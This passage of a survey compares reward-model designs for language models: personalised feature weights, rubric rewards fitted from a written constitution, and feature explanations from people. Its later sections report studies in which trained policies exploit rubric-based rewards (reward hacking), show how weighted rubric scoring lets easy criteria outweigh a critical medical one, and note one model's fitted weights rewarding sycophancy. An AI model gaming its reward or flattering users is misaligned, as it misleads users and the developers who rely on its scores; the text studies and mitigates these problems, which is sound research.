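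However, this result depends on sorting the feature labels automatically. Agreement with manual sorting ranged from 0.448 to 0.764, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The add-on also reduced the larger model's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.73% to zero. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that the features useful for fitting preferences are entangled with those needed for mathematics, which the labels would not have shown.

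### Shared features with personal weights

An ordinary reward model learns one set of weights for everyone. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, always giving the majority's choice disappoints nearly half of them every time. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, therefore gave each person h a separate list of weights:

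r_h = w_h·φ(prompt, response)

The features φ are the same for everyone. Training fits them together with the weights of many raters, so the data must link each choice to an anonymous rater ID. For a new person, the features stay fixed and logistic regression fits only that person's weights.

Barreto and colleagues defined 13 simple properties of a response, such as its length and number of adverbs, and simulated raters who each had a like or dislike for each property. The reward model learned from the raters' choices without being given the properties. After ten comparisons from a new simulated rater, a model with 32 learned features correctly predicted about 70% of that rater's choices.

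Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to the same ten comparisons did no better than leaving it unchanged. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned from pooled labels don't capture how people differ. This makes sense, because if half the raters like adverbs and half dislike them, a feature for adverbs doesn't help a model predict the pooled labels. But the refitting may also have failed because an ordinary last layer has far more than 32 weights, too many to fit to ten comparisons.

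They also analysed how well a reward model's error on its training data estimates its error on new people. With m raters who each judge n pairs, and leaving out smaller terms, the gap shrinks in proportion to

√((A/n + B)/m)

where A measures how much the error varies from one pair to another for the same person, and B measures how much the average error varies between people. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters reduces only the first term. If the total number of comparisons is fixed, the bound is lowest when each one comes from a newly sampled rater.

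The learned features have no names, and different combinations of features and weights can produce the same scores, as in the earlier example with the sum and difference of correctness and length. A personal weight may therefore not correspond to anything the person would recognise. The experiments also involved no human users. The most realistic test used existing reward models in place of people, and the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases.

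### Criteria drawn from a constitution

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) started with written criteria from Anthropic's constitution, a long published document about how its model Claude should behave.

1. Claude Opus 4.7 turned the document into criteria, each with a definition, a scoring scale and notes for the grader. Language models then tried out the criteria on sample responses and revised those that gave inconsistent scores. The final rubric had 329 criteria.
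2. The researchers kept 89 criteria, consisting of those whose scores varied enough in their experiments and any they planned to adjust by hand.
3. The model that they intended to train scored a set of candidate responses on the 89 criteria. These scores are φ.
4. The same model read the full constitution and picked the best response to each prompt, then the best of the rest, until it had ranked them all.
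5. The researchers fitted the weights w that made these rankings most probable.

The formula for step 5 gives the probability of picking response y from those that remain:

P(y) = exp(w·φ(y)) / Σ exp(w·φ(y′))

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model, so the reward has the same form as Abbeel and Ng's.

A linear reward needs each criterion to be one where a higher score is always better or always worse. The rubric therefore scores excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback separately. On a single scale from harsh to soft, the best score would be in the middle, and no weight could give the middle the highest reward.

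Sycophancy has to be measured differently because praise may be deserved. The grader obtains a new response to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed and checks whether the model's judgment changes. Rewarding agreement is difficult because agreement is good only when the user is right. Changing a judgment to please the user is a fault either way, so a single negative weight is enough.

Gaebler and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. They changed selected weights by hand and used each new reward to pick the best response from a fixed set for every training prompt. They then fine-tuned the model to imitate those responses.

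The political experiment raised the weight on developing conservative arguments and lowered the weight on developing liberal ones by the same amount. All three models gave more conservative answers, including on seven groups of topics left out of training, such as abortion and guns. Changing these weights moved the models across a range comparable to the differences among existing models.

They also increased the weights on four helpfulness criteria, using requests where the more helpful response was less safe. The models became more helpful and more harmful. Readable weights let a developer choose how to balance helpfulness and safety, but they don't remove the trade-off.

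The two adjustments were mostly independent. Changing the political weight had little effect on harmfulness, but increasing the helpfulness weight made some models' answers more liberal, especially Gemma's when the reward strongly favoured conservative arguments. Scores for general knowledge and following instructions were broadly stable across settings, although some models scored lower after training.

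### An unwanted weight and biased labels

The weights fitted to Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy, although the constitution in its prompt discourages it. The corresponding weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. A positive weight would reward a policy for sycophancy, and a developer can see this before training. The weight is weaker evidence that Gemma preferred sycophantic answers, because with 89 overlapping criteria it can also reflect another quality that often accompanies sycophancy and that the other scores don't fully capture.

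Gaebler and colleagues then penalised both sycophancy and contradicting users just to appear independent. They measured how much a model's rating of a text changed when the user claimed to like or dislike it. The difference fell substantially in all three models, even when they rated arguments after training on poems and mathematical solutions. A model that gave every text the same rating would show no difference, so this result doesn't prove that the ratings became more accurate.

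A developer can also require desirable criteria to have weights of zero or more and undesirable ones to have weights of zero or less. The rankings then determine how much each criterion counts, but they can't make a desirable criterion lower the reward or an undesirable one raise it. Rewards fitted this way gave similar results.

In another experiment, policies recommended one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to a person with a male or female name. The researchers biased the labels by reversing some of the preferences that went against the stereotype. As they reversed more of these, policies trained with ordinary reward models gave more stereotyped recommendations, and the bias carried over to film recommendations. Policies trained with the rubric reward changed little.

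The rubric has a criterion for treating people differently because of their gender, but none for which gender benefits. It therefore can't directly reward the stereotype, even if the labels favour it. The size of the difference between the two kinds of reward model is less certain, because the ordinary ones learned from 400 job pairs with altered labels, while the rubric reward learned from 200 such pairs plus unaltered rankings from the other experiments.

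Limiting the reward to the rubric's criteria kept out the stereotype, but it would also keep out a legitimate concern that the rubric omits. Biased labels can still affect the reward indirectly, through any listed criterion that correlates with the stereotype.

### Asking people which features mattered

In the mushroom example from *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, people explain their choices using a known list of features. Training gives equal weight to the loss on their overall choices and the loss on their choices about single features.

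The method creates extra training pairs from the features that a person doesn't mention. Suppose the mushrooms have six features and the person mentions only colour and smell. The method swaps the other four features between the mushrooms in every combination and keeps the original label, which turns one comparison into as many as 16. Each swap reverses the difference in a feature without changing the label, so the new pairs push that feature's weight towards zero. In the earlier example, only ten of the 100 pairs could separate the effect of length from that of quality. The person's explanation allows the method to create such pairs.

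In simulations, the method needed fewer comparisons to learn an accurate reward than learning from overall choices alone. The advantage was greatest when only one of the six features mattered. A study with 36 people gave similar results, but the experimenters told the participants which reward function to apply. The study therefore shows that people can report reasons they have been given, but it doesn't show that they know their own reasons. Barreto and colleagues rely on choices alone because people often can't fully explain their preferences.

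Participants who described the relevant features did not report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than those who only made overall choices. But each group had just 12 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The method is harder to use on text. A program can swap the weights of two mushrooms, but swapping the toxicity of two responses means rewriting both without changing anything else, which the paper names as an obstacle.

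### What a written list restores

The table compares these designs with Abbeel and Ng's.

| Design | Source of the features | What measures them | Source of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | A designer | A simulator | An expert's demonstrations |
| SARM | An autoencoder, with names from GPT-4o | The reward model's own network | Preference pairs |
| Liu and colleagues | An autoencoder and counts of active features | A frozen language model | Preference pairs, through a small network |
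| Barreto and colleagues | Training on many raters' choices | The reward model's own network | Each person's choices |
| Gaebler and colleagues | A language model reading a constitution | The model about to be trained | That model's rankings, then the developer |
| *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* | The experimenters | Known values | People's choices and explanations |

The constitution rubric is the closest equivalent, for open-ended text, to the designer's list of features. Its criteria have definitions that a person wrote or can check, its weights are readable, and a property outside the list gets no weight of its own. But a simulator can measure the distance to the next car exactly, whereas a language model has to judge whether an answer overstates certainty. Its judgment may have the same biases towards length, formatting or tone as an ordinary reward model's.

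The list is also incomplete. Gaebler and colleagues warn that training may push a policy towards behaviour that the rubric omits, another case of bias substitution. Their experiments put limited pressure on the reward, because they used it only to select from fixed sets of responses, so they do not establish whether reinforcement learning would exploit the reward.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) show that policies do exploit rubric rewards. They gave a language-model judge known biases and could then reliably reproduce policies that exploited the judge and identify when the training reward began to diverge from real performance.

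A better judge does not solve the problem if the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of three leading language models to compare a model trained on medical questions with the same model before training. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but similar judges assessing overall quality without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. A policy can therefore satisfy the written criteria while getting worse by a broader standard. The judges without the rubric may have their own biases, so the result doesn't establish which answers would serve patients better.

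The way a rubric combines its criteria can add to the problem. A common formula divides the weights of the satisfied criteria by the total weight:

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where sᵢ is 1 if the response meets criterion i and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for the correct dose and 2 each for listing side effects, suggesting a doctor and ending with a summary. An answer with only the correct dose scores 5/11, or 0.45. One with the wrong dose and everything else scores 6/11, or 0.55.

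*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a route to reward hacking, because a response can make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. An alternative is to group several criteria so that a response earns the group's points only if it meets all of them. If all four criteria in the example form one group, a response with the wrong dose earns nothing, but neither does one that meets only the dose criterion.

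*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to prevent exploitation by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the policy doesn't keep optimising the same list. It measures exploitation by how much the training judge's scores exceed those of a stronger judge from another model family. This comparison can reveal criteria that the training judge wrongly marks as met. It is less suited to finding gaps in the rubric, because two judges that apply the same rubric can both miss what it doesn't cover.

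*RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before reinforcement learning. This could fill some of the gaps if the search for faults finds them.
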